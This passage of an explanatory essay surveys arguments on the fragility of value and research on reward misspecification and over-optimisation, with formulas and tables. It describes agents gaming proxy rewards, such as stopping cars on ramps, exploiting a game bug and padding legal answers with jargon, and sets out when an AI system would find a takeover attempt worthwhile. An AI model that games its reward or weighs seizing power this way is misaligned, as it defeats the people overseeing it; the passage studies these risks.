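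Some pairs of values are not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist is fully satisfied with a world that contains as many paperclips as possible. Other pairs are fragile in only one direction. Carlsmith contrasts classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. Optimising hard for the first view produces a world of bliss, and optimising hard for the second produces an empty universe. The empty universe scores 0 on both views, but 0 is the highest possible score only on the negative view. If the world of bliss contains no suffering, it also gets the highest possible score on the negative view, so only the classical utilitarian does badly when the other view is optimised.

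### People with different values

The argument also applies to people, since their values differ too, and Carlsmith asks whether most people would then be "paperclippers relative to each other". Some of his friends would accept a future that repeats the best experience for ever, or one in which everyone lives in an experience machine that simulates a perfect life. In his essay, Yudkowsky counts both as futures in which all value is lost. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might define it slightly differently, and each would then see the others' optimised universe as a waste.

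Carlsmith takes this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. A person's values change a little after reading a book or falling in love. If any small difference in values is fatal, the only safe ruler of the universe is one's present self, and even one's self a moment later could not be trusted.

One possible reply is that people would come to share the same values if they thought for long enough. This is a separate question from fragility, because people might converge even if small differences in final values would be disastrous, or might never converge but differ in ways that do little harm. Another person's ideal future is almost worthless to you only if your values would still differ after reflection and those differences are destructive. Carlsmith considers convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

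The comparison with people shows that the argument needs some measure of how much difference in values is too much. It doesn't refute the argument, because AI systems may differ from people far more than people differ from each other. Carlsmith expects that many people, given complete control, would produce something far better than paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values would not be catastrophic even under extreme optimisation.

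We also have little experience of what people would do with complete control, because checks and balances have mostly kept anyone from having it. A reader of the essay noted that population growth keeps adding people whose values differ from ours and reducing our share of power, yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a fair point about a world where many agents trade and restrain one another, but it is less reassuring about a future in which each agent optimises its own share of the universe. If one agent fills its share with staples and another with thumbtacks, the variety does not benefit someone who cares about neither.

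### Rules about actions

Carlsmith resists the argument's last premise, that something will optimise this strongly, in his essay on how human-like the motives of safe AI systems need to be. He wrote the essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, as a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that present training methods will give AI systems a complicated mix of strange drives, and that the futures that best satisfy those drives will contain nothing we value.

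Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimisation for long-term goals that aren't exactly right leads to a roughly worthless world. But he denies that a safe AI system needs long-term goals that people would be happy to see optimised so hard. He thinks it needs to follow instructions and reject certain kinds of action, such as deceiving people or seizing power. He therefore distinguishes the fragility of value from the fragility of corrigibility. The first is the claim that the best outcome by a slightly wrong utility function is roughly worthless by the true one. The second is the claim that slightly wrong rules about actions would probably lead a powerful system to seize power, even though they produce the same behaviour in training as the right rules. He considers the arguments he has seen for the first claim underdeveloped, and he has seen none like them for the second.

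Carlsmith imagines an AI system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people may also disagree about strange hypothetical cases, and we can still trust both in practice. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible, because only the second task pushes the concept to its limit. Carlsmith suspects that honesty, when it works as a rule, is more like recognising a cat. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing to do.

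How well this works depends on those other grounds. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans to choose from, of which 100 are dishonest, and it uses its concept of honesty to rule out 99 of these and no honest ones. If its other aims are equally likely to favour any of the 901 remaining plans, the chance that it chooses a dishonest one is about 0.1%, compared with 10% without the rule. If dishonest plans always serve its other aims better, it will choose the one it failed to rule out. Carlsmith recognises this danger, which AI researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. The danger is greatest for an agent with many ways of taking over, so he also wants to limit what such agents can do.

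Fragility also affects how much an AI system would gain from taking over, because a world that people have optimised for V may be just as poor by U. If U is scaled so that a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system and a failed one 0, and the system has no objection to the methods involved, an attempt makes sense only when its chance of success exceeds the value of a world run by people. That threshold is 99% if such a world is worth 0.99 to the system, and 1% if it is worth 0.01. A system therefore has less reason to attempt a takeover if its values overlap more with ours, or if it needs few resources to get most of what it wants.

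Carlsmith still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on machines that are smarter than people and whose motives nobody understands. He hopes that earlier, less capable systems will help researchers find an alternative.

### How narrow the target is

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers how likely a future is to come close to the best when nobody is aiming for it. It puts V on a scale where human extinction with no worthwhile successor scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is near-best, or a eutopia, if it scores above 0.9, and mostly great if it scores above 0.5.

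On this scale, a future scores 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future can therefore have a low score and still be wonderful in absolute terms. The essay's example is a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war has ended and nature has recovered. If this utopia scores below 0.6, it is worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Most people would probably find this hard to believe, and Forethought admits that the view isn't intuitively obvious. It adds that an outcome can be worth hoping for even if it would be wrong to gamble on it.

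The common-sense utopia could still lose most of its possible value in ways its inhabitants wouldn't notice. It might be far too small, if a galaxy of flourishing lives is billions of times better than one solar system of them. It might treat digital minds as property, so that their lives are much worse than they could be. Or its citizens might act on the wrong theory of well-being. They could fill the universe with machines that feel bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, or use far more resources to build rich and varied lives when only bliss matters. Whichever they choose, they will have wasted nearly all the possible value according to some reasonable view.

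Most of these futures are good and fall short only because something far better was possible. Some could also be bad, for instance if the digital minds suffer. The essay distinguishes these two kinds of failure, and its concern for the digital minds is both that they might suffer and that they might be much worse off than they could have been.

### Whether value multiplies

To explain how one flaw can do so much damage, Forethought offers a toy model in which V is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A comparison with the average of the same factors, here for five of them, shows how much the multiplication matters:

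| | V as a product | V as an average |
|---|---|---|
| Average future | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Chance of at least half the best | 0.6% | 62% |
| Chance of at least 90% of the best | 0.03% | 0.4% |

Near-best futures are rare whether V is an average or a product. Most futures are still mostly great if V is an average, but hardly any are if it is a product.

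The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five always rise and fall together, perhaps because the same good institutions improve them all, the chance of a future at least half as good as the best, when value is the product of the factors, is about 13% instead of 0.6%. The model shows how easily a future can fall far below the best, but because no factor can be negative, it can't represent futures worse than extinction or be used to estimate how often they would occur.

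The essay's evidence for multiplication comes mostly from analogies. Personal wealth is distributed as it would be if many causes multiplied together, and a life with a good job, good friends and severe depression may be much closer to an average life than to the best one. Both analogies are plausible, but severe depression does so much damage partly because it prevents people from enjoying everything else. The analogy doesn't settle the moral question of whether a lack of diversity or autonomy would spoil a happy civilisation in the same way.

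### Which moral views make the target narrow

Forethought calls a moral view fussy if it counts few futures as mostly great, and easygoing if it counts many. On a view where value grows in proportion to resources, a society that fills the Milky Way but leaves the rest of the universe empty achieves one part in 20 billion of what it could. Forethought also expects the best uses of matter to produce far more value than ordinary good ones, so filling the universe wouldn't be enough. If the best use is a thousand times better than the one people choose, they achieve 0.1% of the possible value even if they use every galaxy.

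There is little direct evidence for such a large difference. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their next most intense. That is far short of a thousandfold difference, and memories of a few extreme moments are weak evidence of what other kinds of minds could feel.

Some views put an upper limit on value. The limit makes a practical difference only if it applies to what humanity itself adds, and then the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small for the limit to matter, and value is again almost proportional to resources.

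Suppose one star system of common-sense utopia gets halfway to the upper limit on value, which is 1, and each further one halves the remaining distance, so g good systems are worth 1 − 2^(−g). Bad systems count equally in the other direction. About 10²² stars are within reach.

| Future | Proportional to resources | Limited, good and bad counted separately | Limited, bad subtracted from good first |
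|---|---|---|---|
| One good system, the rest empty | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All systems good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All good except ten bad ones | almost 1 | 0.001 | almost 1 |
| Half good and half bad, plus one good system | 10⁻²² | 0 | 0.5 |

Counting good and bad separately makes a small utopia mostly great, but ten bad systems out of 10²² are enough to cancel almost all the value. Subtracting the bad first gives an easygoing view, which Forethought finds implausible because, as the last row shows, adding a single good system to a universe where half of all systems are terrible makes that universe mostly great.

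The essay concludes that most plausible views are fussy. The survey of views supports this, but it counts views without showing how credible each one is. If the three views in the table were equally credible, the small utopia's average score would be 0.33, which is low but far above 10⁻²². The essay argues that a simple average gives too little weight to views on which more is at stake. It favours methods that give more weight to views without an upper limit, which are fussy about scale.

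Optimisation can be worthwhile even when the target is narrow. In the toy model with five multiplied factors, an optimiser that raised four of them to 1 and left the fifth to chance would lift the average V from 0.03 to 0.5. An unguided future is unlikely to be near the best on a fussy view, so even imperfect guidance can help a lot, provided it doesn't push the neglected factor towards zero.

Views also differ on how much falling short of the best future matters compared with ending up in a bad one. In another illustration, Forethought gives the common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001 on a view that sets no limit on how good or bad things can get, where the worst feasible future scores −1. Improving that utopia to the best feasible future is worth about as much as turning the worst future into an empty one. On a view that limits how good things can get but not how bad, the utopia scores 0.8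 and the worst future −10,000. The same improvement is worth only as much as replacing a 0.002% chance of the worst future with an equal chance of extinction.

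## What has been measured in AI systems, and what a limit on optimisation guarantees

In a simulator, researchers can write down U and V, train a system to raise U and record what happens to V. But no experiment can settle whether human values are fragile, because nobody can write down V for a whole universe.

### Agents in simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine such tests from four environments: simulations of traffic, an epidemic and a diabetes patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies contained the right goals with the wrong weights. Others replaced a goal with a related quantity, such as average speed in place of commuting time. One measured speed only near the point where two roads merge.

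Pan and colleagues increased the optimisation pressure by making the neural network that controls the agent between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. Larger networks mostly reached a higher U. V fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular network size. In the traffic simulator, for instance, small networks slowed the other cars slightly so that their own could merge, while larger networks stopped their car on the ramp.

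V did not fall with the other four proxies. One of them, in an Atari game, rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and V was the game's score. Agents with larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and the game gives points for passing checkpoints, so a higher U went with a higher V. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which gave them a high U even though they made no progress.

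Pan and colleagues constructed the proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often reversals happen. The count also depends on how they applied pressure. The Atari proxy that underweighted smooth movement counts as harmless in the comparison of network sizes, but when they trained an agent on such a proxy for longer, V rose and then fell.

The diabetes simulator shows how much the verdict depends on which function is used as V. Pan and colleagues based U on the patient's health risk and V on the cost of treatment. Larger networks kept the patient safer by giving more insulin, so they scored worse on V. Laidlaw and colleagues later roughly reversed the roles, basing U on cost and V on health, and V fell again.

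A weak correlation does not explain these results. Pan and colleagues ran each agent 30 times at two stages, when less than 1% of training was complete and when U was at its highest, and correlated U with V across the runs. The correlation was lower in the trained agents but usually still strong, and it was negative only in the traffic simulator with speed as the proxy. V did not fall for the pairs of U and V with the highest correlations, and it fell most for the negatively correlated pair.

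U and V can be highly correlated across each agent's runs even when V falls sharply from one agent to the next. Suppose a small network's runs score (1, 11), (2, 12) and (3, 13) on U and V, and a large network's runs score (11, 1), (12, 2) and (13, 3). The correlation is exactly 1 within each set, but switching to the larger network raises the average U from 2 to 12 and lowers the average V from 12 to 2. Only a correlation across both networks' runs would reveal this reversal, and nobody can compute it before the larger network exists.

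### The rise and fall in language models

Gao and colleagues studied the same question in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. Its score, which they called the gold score, was V. They used its judgements on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model's score then served as U for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

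They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the untuned language model, and set the untuned model's average gold score to 0. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: V = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: V = d · (α − β · ln d)

The α term describes the initial gain and the β term the loss that eventually overtakes it. Under best-of-n, V peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β). It returns to the untuned model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, V loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the peak divergence. By the formula Gao and colleagues used, best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so V can fall very slowly as n increases. If V peaks at 1,000 samples, it takes about 50 billion to return V to its starting level.

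Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula within that range. But it can't hold for arbitrarily large n, because it sends V to minus infinity. A language model with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so as n grows, the gold score must approach that of the answer with the highest U.

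Larger reward models were safer to optimise. As they grew, β shrank smoothly under both methods, while α stayed almost constant under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, so they interpret its decline as greater robustness. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When they used a larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, V started higher, rose less and peaked at almost the same divergence. They had expected the larger model to over-optimise sooner. It didn't, but a comparison of two sizes can't rule out that effect in general.

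### Newer reversals, and cases without one

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats this design with newer models, a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. It asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In its theoretical model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed values, and the search learns about them only from M comparisons between pairs. These comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and for all anyone knows, every other answer has an average V. Even perfect use of the data is therefore no better than choosing the best of 2M answers. If every comparison is relevant to the question at hand, then

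expected gain in V ≤ σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2M))

where σ is the standard deviation of V. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in the experiments, raises this ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. A limit of K on the KL divergence imposes a second ceiling, σ · √(2K). The two are equal when K = ln(1 + 2M), which is 13.3 for 300,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more pressure cannot raise the ceiling and may do harm.

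A curve based on √(ln M) closely fitted the measured peaks. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted about as well, but for the larger ones the square root fitted better. "Peak" here means the best result for up to 8,192 sampled answers, whether or not V had begun to fall by then.

Some reversals come much sooner. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, U rose while accuracy on 84 unseen questions fell from 50% to 33%, a loss of 14 correct answers that could partly be due to chance. A comparison on 320 questions before and after training is much stronger evidence. The model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4, while its answers became longer and gained citations and legal jargon. But U was never a good guide to V in this case,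 since their correlation stayed near zero and was often negative across about 15,000 answers scored during training.

A decline can happen without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train a language model directly on people's choices deteriorate in a similar way at high divergence. The survey also calls improvement followed by decline inevitable for a broad class of methods related to best-of-n. That claim needs a condition on U, because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n at every n, so with such a model V never falls. The same paper proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order.

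V can also keep rising when U is imperfect. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) discourages a language model from writing text outside the reward model's training data. With this restriction, U and the gold score both rose throughout training for three sizes of reward model, whereas the usual methods over-optimised. The result supports Gao and colleagues' explanation of the decline, though a reversal might still come with more training than the experiment used.

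Another remedy is to collect new judgements and retrain U as the language model changes. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β · d · ln k. Going from three rounds to nine should help as much as going from one to three. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold model to test repeated retraining and found that over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable method, although it left less room for optimisation.

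### Stopping early

If the gold score rises and then falls during optimisation, the obvious response is to stop at the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty made the model stop sooner along the same curve. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

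Someone who can measure V during training can keep the best version so far, which will be no worse than the starting point, apart from measurement error. Without such measurements, stopping early guarantees nothing about V. A past trend is a poor guide when V can fall suddenly, as it did in four of Pan and colleagues' tests.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents without measuring V, by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each of their three detectors, on at least one of the five tasks, ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time; guessing would achieve 50%. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a diagnostic based on the tail of the scores, but presents it as a pre-deployment audit that still requires independent verification against the truth.

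### What a correlation guarantees

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, optimising U avoids reward hacking if V stays at or above its level under the base policy, where U and V have a positive correlation r. This is a lower standard than stopping at the best point.

They tested this definition in five environments. Three are versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulators, and one is a chatbot with a large reward model as V and a small one as U. In the last, a toy world, a robot should water tomatoes but also scores on U by standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median V over five runs, and higher is better:

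| Environment | Base policy | Trained on U alone | Trained on U but kept near the base policy | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Unrestricted training on U left V lower than it was under the base policy in all five cases, although U and V were positively correlated under the base policy each time. Restricted training raised V in all five. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on V itself in the traffic and diabetes simulators, but only 21% in the epidemic simulator. These figures are favourable to restriction because the fourth column shows the type and strength of restriction that gave the best result on V. A designer who can't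 measure V would have to guess both.

In the diabetes simulator, restricting the agent to actions close to the base policy's gave no improvement. Results improved when the restriction also kept the situations the agent reached close to those the base policy reaches. An agent that gives slightly too little insulin at every step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

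Laidlaw and colleagues support their method with a lower bound on the gain in V. Let P be the base distribution and Q the distribution after optimisation. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their base averages, and write ΔU and ΔV for the gains. Under P, the quantity U − rV averages 0 and has a variance of 1 − r². Therefore

ΔU − r · ΔV = Σ P · (U − rV) · (Q/P − 1)

ΔU − r · ΔV ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ²

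ΔV ≥ (ΔU − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Here χ² = Σ P · (Q/P − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares.

For best-of-n without ties, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If U is normally distributed and r is 0.9, the best of ten draws has a ΔU of 1.54 and a χ² of 4.26. The bound is then (1.54 − 0.90)/0.9, or about 0.71. With a hundred draws, ΔU is 2.51 but the term subtracted from it is 3.06, so the bound no longer guarantees any gain.

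Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the exact worst case. Among all functions V that have a correlation of r with U under the base policy, the lowest possible gain is

r · ΔU − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔU²)

The results for r = 0.9 are:

| Worlds drawn (n) | ΔU | ΔV guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | ΔV guaranteed by Liu and colleagues | ΔV if U and V are jointly normal |
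|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.68 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.61 | −0.60 | 2.26 |

The second bound guarantees a larger gain in small searches, but both bounds reach zero at the same point, where ΔU² = (1 − r²) · χ². For r = 0.9, both guarantees run out just before 60 draws. They last for about 1,000 draws if r is 0.99 and for only three if r is 0.4.

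The gap between the guarantee and the jointly normal prediction is large because a correlation gives little information about the top of the range. For example, one V that has a correlation of 0.9 with U rises with U until U is about 1.8 standard deviations above average, then falls to about −2.5 by the time U reaches 3. Only 4% of worlds lie beyond the turning point, so they barely affect the correlation, but the world with the highest U in a hundred draws is one of them 98% of the time. That world's expected V is the −0.60 in the table.

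Both bounds also require the optimised policy to do only things that the base policy sometimes does. If it does anything else, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments a policy could improve both U and V, yet the bound never rises above zero. In those environments, an agent that only accepts guaranteed gains would keep the base policy.

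The chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour far more heavily than the KL divergence does. If optimisation makes an answer a million times as likely as before, the KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 13.8, while the chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. In the chatbot experiment, V was only slightly higher with a chi-squared penalty (16.94) than with a KL penalty (16.81), compared with 16.37 for the base policy.

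Liu and colleagues turned their formula into a training method that, at each stage, improves the agent's result under the worst V consistent with the assumed correlation. The resulting agents had better worst-case scores than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected given that they were trained for that criterion, but the two methods scored about the same on the actual V. Liu and colleagues' more important finding for practice was that Laidlaw and colleagues' agents still reached situations that the base policy never visits, because the network that estimates the divergence had received too little training. A guarantee based on the divergence therefore depends on how accurately the divergence is estimated.

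The method also needs a value for r, which nobody knows without measuring V. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. The guarantee may fail if the real correlation is lower than the assumed one.

### Sampling from the top fraction

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits optimisation without assuming anything about how U and V correlate. It draws a world at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by U, instead of looking for the highest U. With q = 1%, it picks from the top 1% of worlds by U, in proportion to their base probabilities.

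No world then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, because the quantilizer only discards worlds and rescales the rest. For any cost C that is never negative,

E_Q[C] = Σ Q · C ≤ Σ (P/q) · C = E_P[C] / q

If a world drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, a world chosen by the quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. This holds even if every catastrophic world has a very high U. Lumifer's rule for avoiding siren worlds, which is to take the first acceptable world, is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of worlds that are acceptable.

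Best-of-n obeys a similar limit, since it makes no world more than n times as likely as before. A quantilizer with the same limit scores slightly higher on U. If U is normally distributed, the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with an average of 2.51 for the best of a hundred samples.

A quantilizer gives up the gains from a more thorough search. If U and V are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, drawing at random from the top 1% by U raises V by 1.33 standard deviations on average, whereas taking the best of a million draws by U would raise it by 2.43. Reducing q, the fraction drawn from, recovers some of the difference but weakens the guarantee in proportion.

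The guarantee is also relative to the base distribution. If one base world in a hundred is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 1% may choose a catastrophic world every time. The bound does not guarantee any improvement in V either. It applies to regret, because regret is never negative, but it allows the expected regret to be a hundred times that of a random draw. If an agent quantilizes each of its decisions separately, the factors of 1/q multiply. After six decisions at q = 10%, a harmful sequence could be a million times as likely as under the base policy. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans.

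### From training runs to whole worlds

These experiments show that a reversal can occur in working systems despite a positive correlation, and that restricting the search often prevents one. They provide little evidence about how often reversals would occur among the objectives people actually use, because Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be wrong, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments in which earlier work had already found reward hacking.

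The experiments also stop far short of U's peak. Picking the best of 60,000 answers applies about 16 bits of optimisation, while finding one of Armstrong's siren worlds, at one in 10¹²⁰, would take about 399. Reinforcement learning can reach behaviour that sampling would never find, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the highest possible U. The falls in V are therefore evidence about reversal and loss relative to a base policy, not about the world that is best by U.

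In the language-model experiments, even V is a stand-in for what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit their chatbot's gold model as well, so they did not train the chatbot on it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure the gap between the gold score and what people want. A gold score that keeps rising therefore doesn't prove that people would keep preferring the answers.

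Choosing a base policy is also harder for a whole world. The traffic simulator starts from a model of ordinary driving, and restricted agents did well partly because ordinary driving is reasonably good by V. There is no comparable record of ordinary behaviour for plans to rebuild society or settle other galaxies. If the base distribution gives such plans no probability, the chi-squared bounds don't apply to them and a quantilizer never selects them. If it gives them some probability, the guarantees depend on how good those plans already are on average.

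Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate U deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.
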